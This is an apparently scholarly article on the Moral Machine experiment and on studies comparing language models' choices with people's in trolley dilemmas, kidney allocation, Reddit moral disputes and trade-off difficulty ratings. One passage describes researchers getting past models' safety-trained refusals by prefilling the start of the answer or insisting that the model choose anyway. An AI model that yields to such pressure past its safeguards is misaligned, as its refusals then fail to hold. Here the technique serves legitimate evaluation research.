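The preferences for young people and for people of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more than the others did, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The researchers grouped countries by how far the strength of their preferences was above or below the average, so two countries can belong to different clusters even though most people in both would spare the child.

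People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The researchers think that experience of inequality or weakly enforced rules may influence moral preferences, but they don't claim to have identified the causes.

### What the clicks can and cannot support

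With millions of answers, random error is tiny, but the sample still includes only people who chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues accept that their samples may not represent any country's population and advise policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. The scenarios also remove all uncertainty by telling participants who is an executive and who will die, which a real car could only estimate.

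The status result should be interpreted with particular care. The researchers sorted characters for the scenarios by perceived "social value," with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. They said they did not endorse these rankings, and the published result compares only executives with homeless people. Even so, participants who thought status should be irrelevant had no way to say so and could only choose on some other basis, such as whether the car would have to swerve.

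In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally. In this example, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second group preferred equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

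The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. This suggests that the overall pattern didn't depend on who visited the site, at least in these two countries. But it also shows that forced choices can easily produce a large majority for saving women among people who mostly don't want a car to consider gender at all. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the site made people choose between black and white characters. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

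*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) argues that the wording favoured equality because the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate third option would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The reply points out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, so the wording mattered, though not enough to explain the result for gender.

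The creators also had unpublished data from sliders that participants could move after a session to show how much each attribute should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from each person's choices, and more than 99% of the people who saw them moved at least one. These 585,531 people still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common position for fitness, gender, role and action. It was also the most common for status, although the same people's choices had favoured executives. The creators concede that the choices may reveal a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

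So the evidence from both sides suggests that the status result does not show how people want cars to behave. The two sides still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but most people who used the sliders did not. The slider users had volunteered and had just judged 13 accidents, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants answered a general question about programming. Someone could, without contradiction, save the child in a particular accident but object to a rule that ranks people by age. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that considered them, but the second car used age, gender and status together, so people may have rejected it because of gender and status rather than age.

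Treating people equally also doesn't settle every choice. If a car must hit either a child or an old man and ignores their ages, it still needs another basis for deciding, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

### The same choice for different reasons

Moral Machine participants could weigh all nine attributes or follow a simple rule, such as never swerving. If one person spared a child because she had more years ahead of her, and another did so because adults have a duty to protect children, the site would record the same choice for both.

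Bago and colleagues also gave their participants the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that separately measures willingness to harm some people to help more people and impartial concern for everyone. Approval of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with willingness to harm, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern. This supports Kahane and Everett's doubts about calling such answers utilitarian, since a utilitarian should score high on both.

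*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) tries to infer people's principles from their choices by scoring the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine participants against several ethical theories. It counts how often each person's 13 choices followed or broke a theory's principle. A high score shows that the theory fits the choices, but another theory may fit them just as well. For example, if saving the larger group never requires the car to swerve, a person who always saves the larger group and a person who always prefers inaction will give identical answers.

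## Do language models choose as people do?

Like most people, most language models choose to have a car spare humans rather than pets and larger groups rather than smaller ones. On other questions, models often differ from people and from one another, and many favor one side more strongly than the public does. Some also change their answers when only the labels on the options change, which can make it hard to tell what they would choose.

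### How researchers test a model

Researchers describe a dilemma to a model in words and record which of two answers it gives. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the Moral Machine's scenarios into text. His prompt described two outcomes of a brake failure, "Case 1" and "Case 2", including who would die and who would live in each, and asked the model which case was better.

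Safety training makes many models decline such questions. Takemoto discarded any reply that didn't clearly pick a case, while other researchers pressed models to choose. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, up to the point where it had to name whom the car should save. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on published dilemmas. When a model replied that as an AI it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose from the options anyway.

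Jin and colleagues found that models gave definite answers about pets and numbers of lives but avoided choosing by gender. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants didn't want cars to consider gender either, so forcing a model to choose by gender may make it look further from public opinion than it is.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. To account for this randomness, researchers can ask each question several times or, as Takemoto did, ask thousands of different questions once each and average the results.

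From these answers they calculate an effect for each attribute, just as the Moral Machine team did for people. They use "preferences" to mean only these patterns in a model's answers. Takemoto compares the model's nine effects with the nine human ones by calculating the Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A distance of zero means all nine effects match.

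An example with only two attributes shows how the measure behaves. The human effects were 0.49 for age (in favour of the young) and 0.06 for action (in favour of staying on course). Suppose that an invented model always spares the younger group. Its effects are 1 and 0, so its distance from people is

√((1 − 0.49)² + (0 − 0.06)²) = √(0.2601 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.51.

The table adds two other invented models.

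| Who answers | Effect of age | Effect of action | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Model that always spares the younger group | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Model that always stays on course | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Model that answers at random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The model that always sides with the human majority on age scores as slightly further from people than the one that answers at random. People spare the younger group about 75% of the time, so sparing it 100% of the time is about as far from their choices as sparing it 50% of the time. The measure scores *distributional alignment*, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of human answers. For anyone who only wants a model to give the most common human answer, the separate effects are needed as well as the distance.

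### From four models to 75

Takemoto first tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He generated 50,000 scenarios but gave GPT-4 only 10,000 because of the cost. The small Llama 2 model gave a usable answer about 80% of the time, and the others did so at least 95% of the time. A larger Llama 2 model almost never answered, so he left it out.

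GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the choices closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were the furthest away. Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people, and Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured women and pedestrians more strongly than people do, and mildly favoured less fit people over athletes, the reverse of the human preference. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people about whom to spare, but its preferences for humans, larger groups and those obeying the law were all stronger than people's.

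*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to many more models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Many had effects above 0.5 for both species (sparing humans over animals) and number (sparing more lives over fewer). Some had priorities opposite to those of people, while others leaned the same way as people but more strongly, with effects more than 0.3 higher.

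By January 2026 there were enough models to ask whether size makes a difference. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. They came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families, and some models appear more than once because he ran them with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Larger models were generally closer to people. The best-fitting curve was a power law,

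D ∝ S^(−0.10),

where D is the distance from people and S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has a distance about 21% shorter, because 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), so two models of the same size can still differ a lot.

Larger models also tend to be newer and to come from particular companies. To separate these influences, Takemoto used a mixed-effects analysis, which estimates the overall trend while allowing each family of models its own typical distance and its own rate of improvement with size. The effect of size remained after he also controlled for release date and extended reasoning. Release date added nothing once he accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to show. We therefore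 can't tell from this study whether later models follow the same curve.

Extended reasoning brought small models' choices closer to people's but made little difference to those of the largest models. Takemoto's coefficients allow a rough calculation of both effects, assuming he entered model size in billions of parameters, as in his lists of models. The distances below come from his simplest analysis, and the effect of reasoning comes from his fullest one.

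| Parameters (billions) | Expected distance from people | Change in distance with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | +4% |

A distance of 0.71 is still large. The three strongest human effects (species, number and age) are all at least 0.49, so a model that answered at random would be at least √(3 × 0.49²) ≈ 0.85 from people. The largest models are closer than that, but not by much. Some of the remaining distance may come from models agreeing with the human majority too consistently. That is much less worrying than preferring pets to humans, but a single distance can't show which of the two faults a model has.

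Takemoto used published estimates of the GPT and Claude models' sizes because their makers don't disclose them. Takemoto compared the models with the average choices of the Moral Machine's visitors, so a model that came closer to that average might be moving away from the views of any given country.

### When the labels decide

These comparisons assume that a model's choices depend on the people in the scenario. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this by repeating Takemoto's 2023 experiment with trivial changes. They reproduced his results for Llama 2 almost exactly, then relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose (B) when it gave a usable reply, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

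A model that always chose (B) should have shown no preferences, since it would be ignoring who was in each group. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences to the way Takemoto had generated his scenarios. In the comparisons of number, the larger group was given one label about three times as often as the other. The comparisons of species, age, status, fitness and gender had the same imbalance. A model that gave the same label every time would seem to favour one side by 75% to 25%, an effect of about 0.5, which is as large as the real human preference for the young.

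When the scenarios were balanced, several small models chose more or less at random on many attributes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B (the version with 70 billion parameters) still had consistent preferences, but these differed in many respects from those Takemoto reported in 2023.

Oh and Demberg then gave the balanced scenarios to four open models in 16 formats that varied details such as the labels, the order of the options and the punctuation. Llama 2 never gave the same answer in all 16 formats. Llama 3.1 70B did in 12.61% of scenarios, which is far more often than chance would produce but far less often than one would want from an adviser.

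How consistently that model answered depended on the attribute. In scenarios where the groups differed in only one respect, the researchers compared its answers to the original question, a reformatted version, and that reformatted version with lettered labels added. The table shows how often the three answers were not all the same. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the figure would be 75%.

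| Difference between the groups | Llama 3.1 70B's answers not all the same |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer characters | 22% |
| Higher or lower status | 45% |
| Fit or less fit | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Women or men | 70% |

So this model had a real tendency to save humans and larger groups, but its choices between women and men were close to random. People's choices are not perfectly stable either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even philosophers' answers depend on the order of the cases. But it would be strange for a person to save a different group because a label had changed from "Case 1" to "(A)".

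The labels also make the 2026 scaling result harder to interpret. Takemoto generated his new scenarios with the method from his first paper. He cites Oh and Demberg but doesn't say whether he corrected the imbalance they found. In their tests, the smaller models tended to depend most on the labels. Part of the improvement with size might therefore come from larger models responding more to the content of the options, rather than from a change in which people they favour. Repeating the analysis with balanced scenarios would show how much of the trend remains.

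### The same scenarios in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues presented every pair of groups in both orders so that order would not skew the results. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and tested 19 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The newest models were from 2024.

The comparison between models and people covered six attributes, leaving out law, action and whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians. A model's score on each attribute was how often it spared the side that most people favour, as a share between 0 and 1. The distance between a model's six scores and people's could therefore be at most √6, or about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Llama 3 had distances below 0.6. A model that differed from people by 24.5 percentage points on every attribute would have a distance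 of 0.6.

These distances aren't comparable with Takemoto's. He measures each attribute's effect as the difference between two shares, so a gap of 24.5 points in one share becomes a gap of 0.49 in the effect. A distance of 0.6 on Jin's scale would be about 1.2 on Takemoto's, even before adding the three missing attributes.

GPT-4o mini's choices differed most from people's. It spared humans over pets every time and was nearly as one-sided on other attributes. The models least like people generally had more extreme preferences for women, the young and people of high status. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's difference from people to a lack of diversity in its answers. Their decision to set the temperature to zero may also have contributed. At that setting, a model that gave a 75% probability to sparing the child in every scenario would spare the child every time. This can't explain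 why some models were closer to people than others, since all 19 had the same setting, but it may have made many of them look more rigid than they are.

For most models, Jin and colleagues found no tendency to match people better in widely spoken languages, which have more text to learn from. Llama 3.1 70B was equally far from people in English and Icelandic (a distance of 0.58), and it was closer to them in Luxembourgish (0.37) than in Spanish (0.68).

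The language of the question affected the choices. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in other languages, and it hardly favoured fit people in Hungarian and Kazakh. The evidence that these differences are cultural is weak. The researchers had human answers by country and model answers by language, so they matched the two using estimates of how many people speak each language in each country. They checked some of the translations, but slightly odd phrasing could also shift a model's answers.

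They also tested rewording, using five paraphrases, 14 languages and two Llama 3 models. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer 75.9% of the time, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses. This is more encouraging than the result from Oh and Demberg, whose test, however, was harder to pass because it used 16 formats and counted only complete agreement.

### Levers, friends and bribes

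Besides Moral Machine dilemmas, researchers have given models the philosophers' own cases. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old versions of GPT-3.5, given dilemmas from Greene's experiments, reproduced the difference in how people judge the switch and footbridge cases.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a popular online game. Some of the dilemmas are standard, and others involve lobsters, the Mona Lisa or a time machine. Players had already cast millions of votes on each one. The researchers told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer yes or no. The models, all available by mid-2025, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

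In the original switch case, all the models pulled the lever, as did 73% of the players. All the models also pulled it when that meant dying in place of the five, but only 38% of players said they would. Players at least have to imagine their own deaths, but a language model has no life to give up, so its answer looks more like an opinion about what somebody else should do.

Ding's team also told the models to follow one of ten moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, altruism or loyalty to family. Prompts about altruism, fairness and virtue brought the models' choices closest to the players', while prompts about family, law and self-interest often moved them further away. A company that writes such an instruction into its product may therefore influence the model's choices as much as training does.

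The models that used extended reasoning were more decisive but did not always agree more closely with the players. This does not necessarily contradict Takemoto's result, since he measured something else and found that the benefit of reasoning nearly disappears in very large models.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that some of the wordings Ding and colleagues print probably differ from what the players saw. As printed, 72% of players would kill their own mother to save five people, yet 75% would kill a stranger to save one friend. It is hard to believe that the same public gave both answers. Another item tells the player that she is a reincarnated being who will live forever and asks what she will do, and 49% supposedly answered "yes." If the wordings do differ, the human percentages for those items can't be used as a standard. The result for the original switch case is safer,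 because it agrees with other surveys.

Models disagree with one another regardless of the votes. For instance, when a trolley was heading for a good citizen, DeepSeek V3 and Grok-3 pulled the lever to kill a criminal instead, but GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 did not. Xu, Zhu and Yan found similar differences in a much larger test of nine models, with 50,400 trials involving characteristics that discrimination law protects. All nine showed biases, but the groups they favoured varied with the model and the dilemma. The open models favoured marginalised groups more strongly than the closed ones did.

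### Leaning towards inaction, and towards "no"

The models' readiness to pull the lever in the famous case doesn't carry over to less familiar ones. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used realistic dilemmas like those people might bring to a chatbot, and asked models either to advise someone or to answer as a study participant would. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

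The first study compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and in these the models were more altruistic than the participants. The others set a better outcome against a moral rule. In these, Cheung and colleagues found that the models had a stronger omission bias than people did and usually endorsed doing nothing.

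A second study, with 490 people, repeated this result and found another bias that people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no," even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting.

An invented example shows how to tell the two biases apart. In 100 versions of a dilemma, the question is "Should I report him?", and the model answers "no" to 80 of them. In another 100, the question is "Should I keep quiet?", and it answers "no" to 60.

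1. The model recommends reporting in 20% of the first set and 60% of the second.
2. On average it recommends reporting 40% of the time. If people do so 55% of the time, the model leans more towards inaction than they do.
3. It says "no" in (80 + 60) / 2 = 70% of all its answers. Someone who ignored the wording would say "no" 50% of the time, because a "no" to one question means the same as a "yes" to the other.

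If a researcher asked only the first question, the model would seem to recommend reporting 20% of the time, and the researcher would greatly overestimate its reluctance to act. Tests in which "yes" always means pulling the lever, such as Ding's, can't separate these two tendencies either.

Someone who asks a chatbot "Should I step in?" may get different advice from someone who asks "Should I stay out of it?", although they face the same decision. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes Maier warning people not to rely uncritically on such models' advice. No moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether the question calls for a "yes" or a "no," though the results don't show that doing nothing was the wrong advice in any particular case.

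### The same verdict without the same reasons

A model may make the same choice as a person for different reasons. In 2023, Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain why it had spared a less fit group over an equal number of athletes. It often answered that fewer people would die, though the groups were the same size, and it frequently gave the same explanation after saving the smaller of two groups. Even a sensible explanation would have been weak evidence of the model's reasons, since a model can produce a plausible justification that had no influence on its choice.

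Changing the case is a better test. If someone objects to an act because it is cruel, she should stop objecting when a new detail makes it kind. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 30 short descriptions of everyday acts. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.95. Schröder's team changed the wording of each description slightly, but enough to change its meaning. They collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked each model ten times.

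| Act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |

The correlations between models' and people's ratings were between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original descriptions, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the rewritten ones. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o mini changed its ratings by only 0.42. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording more than from similar meaning.

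That goes further than their data. Some of the new descriptions are bizarre, such as offering to help a neighbour paint his dog, and people disagreed widely about many of them. None of the acts was a trolley case, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025. A more capable model might notice that "shame" had become "shave." But the experiment shows that a correlation of 0.99 on familiar examples does not guarantee agreement on new ones.

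Oh and Demberg's models changed their answers when the meaning stayed the same, while Schröder's had the opposite fault and kept nearly the same ratings when the meaning changed. A model that weighed the values at stake would do neither. Testing for this requires varying both the details that matter and the details that don't within the same dilemma, and most comparisons with the public do only part of that.

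People object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to pulling a switch, whether out of a learned aversion or because of the man's rights. GPT-3.5 could reproduce this contrast without either reason, because people have written so much about both cases. To learn more about why it answers as it does, researchers would have to use an unfamiliar story with the same structure.

Training a model on more human answers may not be enough to close the gap between its answers and people's. Schröder's study tested four models, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. On the rewritten descriptions, Centaur's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the original Llama model.

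## Can an AI system tell that a choice is hard?

Language models can describe a choice as hard, but in tests they seldom behave as if it were. They give nearly the same answer every time to questions that divide people, and they rarely toss a coin when researchers allow it. Some philosophers argue that a system built to maximise a score can't represent a hard choice at all. That argument is strong for a program that ranks patients by a formula but weaker for a language model.

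### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked AI models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They took their questions from three earlier studies of people, so they could compare the models' answers directly with people's. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

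In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs varied only one of these, and the other five set them against each other. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their answers about dependents were less predictable, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more.

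Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. The corresponding figures for the models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. One person asked the same question 60 times might also repeat herself, so the comparison may seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the spread of a model's answers matters because anyone who relies on such a system will put many questions to a single model. That is a good reason to measure the spread, but a repeated answer doesn't prove that the model missed the difficulty, since a person can find a choice agonising and still make the same choice every time.

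The second experiment tested how models weigh one attribute against another. It used eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people and all the models agreed on the best two types and the worst two. People usually gave age more weight than drinking, but they might choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

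Rankings like these work like alphabetical order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. Someone who ranked patients this way, with age first, would never be torn between two patients of different ages, because no other factor could make up for being older.

The third experiment used pairs of patients that had divided people in earlier research, along with pairs in which one patient was better in every respect. In the one-sided pairs, typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. In several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours he could work afterwards, and less to how long he had waited. For many models, nothing outweighed a record of serious crimes.

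### When a coin toss is allowed

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, "flip a coin." People chose it at fairly similar rates across the pairs. Most of the models hardly ever chose it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still far less often than people did. Changing the third option to "Both patients deserve the kidney," "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected a few models somewhat, but the models still rarely chose it.

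This is better evidence than the lack of spread, because the models had a way to avoid choosing and didn't use it, but it isn't conclusive. Chang thinks a coin toss is the wrong response to a hard choice, so a model's refusal to toss could in principle be consistent with her view. The rewordings help here, because a model that rejected coin tosses could still have answered that both patients deserved the kidney. People who toss may also do so because they think the patients are equal.

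The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They had answers from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained four open models on 30 answers from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77% when the only options were the two patients, and from 45% to 66% when the coin toss was included. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well.

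All four models tossed a coin only after fine-tuning. Dickerson and colleagues found that more than 60% of these tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and that the models did not toss one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. They conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

The figures don't quite establish that. Suppose that for every pair, 30% of people toss a coin, and a model also tosses 30% of the time. The model matches the population perfectly, but each test answer comes from one person, and the model can't predict which people will toss. So 70% of its tosses will be on questions where the person chose a patient, and it will miss 70% of the people's tosses. A fairer test would compare how often the model tosses on each pair with the share of people who do.

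### Where people split

The same pattern appears outside hospitals. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote each post in neutral language, and the researchers discarded any post that the model could still trace to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each.

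They asked each of ten language models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given. For each dilemma, they then measured distributional alignment by the gap between two shares:

gap = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|.

The average gap was 0.25 for the best models, all versions of GPT, and 0.28 for the Claude models. Drawing the verdicts from a mixture of models reduced the average gap to 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender didn't help.

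The gaps were small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models where people split almost evenly. In those evenly split cases, the GPT models therefore gave one of the two verdicts about 84% of the time on average. Even the best models often settled on a single verdict in such cases, usually "acceptable."

Part of this trend follows from how the gap is calculated. A model that always sides with the majority has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, even though it behaves the same way both times. The result therefore shows that models' answers stay lopsided when people are closely divided, not that models get worse at moral questions as the questions get harder.

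Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a language model to identify the values in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. The two lists shared nine values, so the difference was mostly in how heavily the models relied on them. For example, autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

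Two explanations from different commenters will differ more than two from the same model, so some of this contrast comes from comparing many people with one model. The contrast still matters to someone asking for advice, because 30 replies on the forum will include considerations that she would probably not find in 30 replies from one model.

The researchers widened the range by telling the model to reason with values that people mention on a given topic. This improved alignment by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. So models can produce more varied judgments when their instructions include varied values, but this doesn't show that they can tell which dilemmas need varied judgments.

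People can also be divided over a choice that none of them finds hard, as when 16 commenters are certain that a man was wrong and 16 are certain that he wasn't. A model could match that split exactly by confidently answering "wrong" half the time and "not wrong" the other half.

### Rating a choice as hard

A more direct approach is to ask models how difficult a choice is. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) did this in *Crocodile Tears*, using a test that the psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner had designed for people. The test distinguishes *sacred values*, which people think they shouldn't trade for ordinary gains, from *secular values*, such as money and convenience. A *routine trade-off* is between two secular values, a *taboo trade-off* is between a sacred value and a secular one, and a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values.

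In one tragic trade-off, the head of a company can afford either to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution. People find tragic trade-offs the hardest and taboo ones the easiest. In tragic and routine trade-offs, they choose each option about equally often.

Hubbard and colleagues ran 60 trials in April 2025, 15 with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B. The models chose on a sliding scale, so they could stay in the middle, and then rated how difficult the choice was.

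| Trade-off | Example | Average difficulty | Option 1 | No decision | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Worker safety or higher profits | 2.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Routine | Higher pay or a shorter commute | 4.93 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Tragic | Worker safety or less pollution | 4.69 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

As a group, the models rated tragic trade-offs about as difficult as routine ones. But they nearly always chose the same side on the tragic ones, while on the routine ones they mostly stayed in the middle or varied. GPT-4o reproduced the human order of difficulty in 13 of its 15 trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only once and usually rated the routine choice as harder than the tragic one.

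In *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, David Kidd compares the chatbots to a politician who pretends to agonise over a decision and then does the predictable thing. He worries that people will trust a chatbot's advice because it seems to take the problem seriously.

The worry is reasonable, but the results don't establish pretence. Someone can sincerely find it hard to choose between safety and pollution and still think that immediate danger to workers comes first. The trials also covered only two tragic dilemmas, in which Option 1 was worker safety and flood prevention respectively. Option 1 was far ahead of Option 2 in the routine trade-offs too, where there was no such reason to favour it. Given how much labels and order affected the models that Oh and Demberg tested, a preference for the first option may explain part of the uniformity.

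### Why a single score leaves no room for a hard choice

Wang thinks many AI systems could not recognise a hard choice, however well they performed in such tests. He calls this the *identification problem*. His main examples are systems that make decisions themselves, such as the planner in a driverless car. A planner usually combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single weighted score and picks the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by testing them in scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights reflect a defensible view about who should bear which risks.

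An invented example shows what this method leaves out. A program scores patients by the years of life a kidney would give them and the years they have already waited. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 2. Patient B would gain 6 and has waited 6. If the weight on years gained is w, and the weight on waiting is 1 − w, the scores are

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6.

1. If w is 0.51, A scores 6.08 and gets the kidney.
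2. If w is 0.49, A scores 5.92 and B gets the kidney.
3. If w is exactly 0.50, they tie. But if A would gain one more month, A wins.

The choice between a weight of 0.49 and one of 0.51 decides who gets the kidney, though no doctor could say why 0.51 is better. The program's output doesn't show how close the decision was. The program can only rank the patients or declare a tie. An extra month for one patient would break that tie, but a doctor torn between the two patients would still be torn, as in the small-improvement argument.

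Engineers can avoid assigning weights by using *Pareto optimisation*. This method discards every option that is *dominated*, meaning that some other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It would rule out a patient who would gain 5 years and has waited 5 years, because B does better on both counts. It would keep both A and B, since each is better than the other in one respect.

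But two options can stay on the list for very different reasons. Patient C, for example, would gain 20 years of life and has waited 5. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B has waited a year longer, but few people would hesitate to choose C. Someone who values a year of waiting as much as a year of life gained would score A and B equally, at 12 points each, while someone else may find the choice between them hard. The method gives the same result in all these cases, so it can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or a tie.

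The designers of an AI system don't expect it to recognize a hard choice. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They identified the policies under which reducing deaths, for example, would require making access less equal between regions, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once a policy is in place, a formula ranks every patient, even when the choice is hard.

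The liver study also suggests a limit to Wang's complaint. If people recognise the hard choice and make it when they adopt the policy, it matters less that the formula can't detect one. The danger is greater when engineers adjust the weights until a car drives smoothly and nobody notices that they have made a moral choice.

Wang also objects to learning the weights from people's choices. If a doctor gives the kidney to A, she may have preferred A, picked arbitrarily, or started with no preference and reasoned her way to one. The record looks the same in each case, so a system trained on it may learn a firm preference that nobody had. Even experts who agreed completely about values might think that no single set of weights was correct, and then any set the engineers picked would misrepresent their view.

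### Letting the weights disagree

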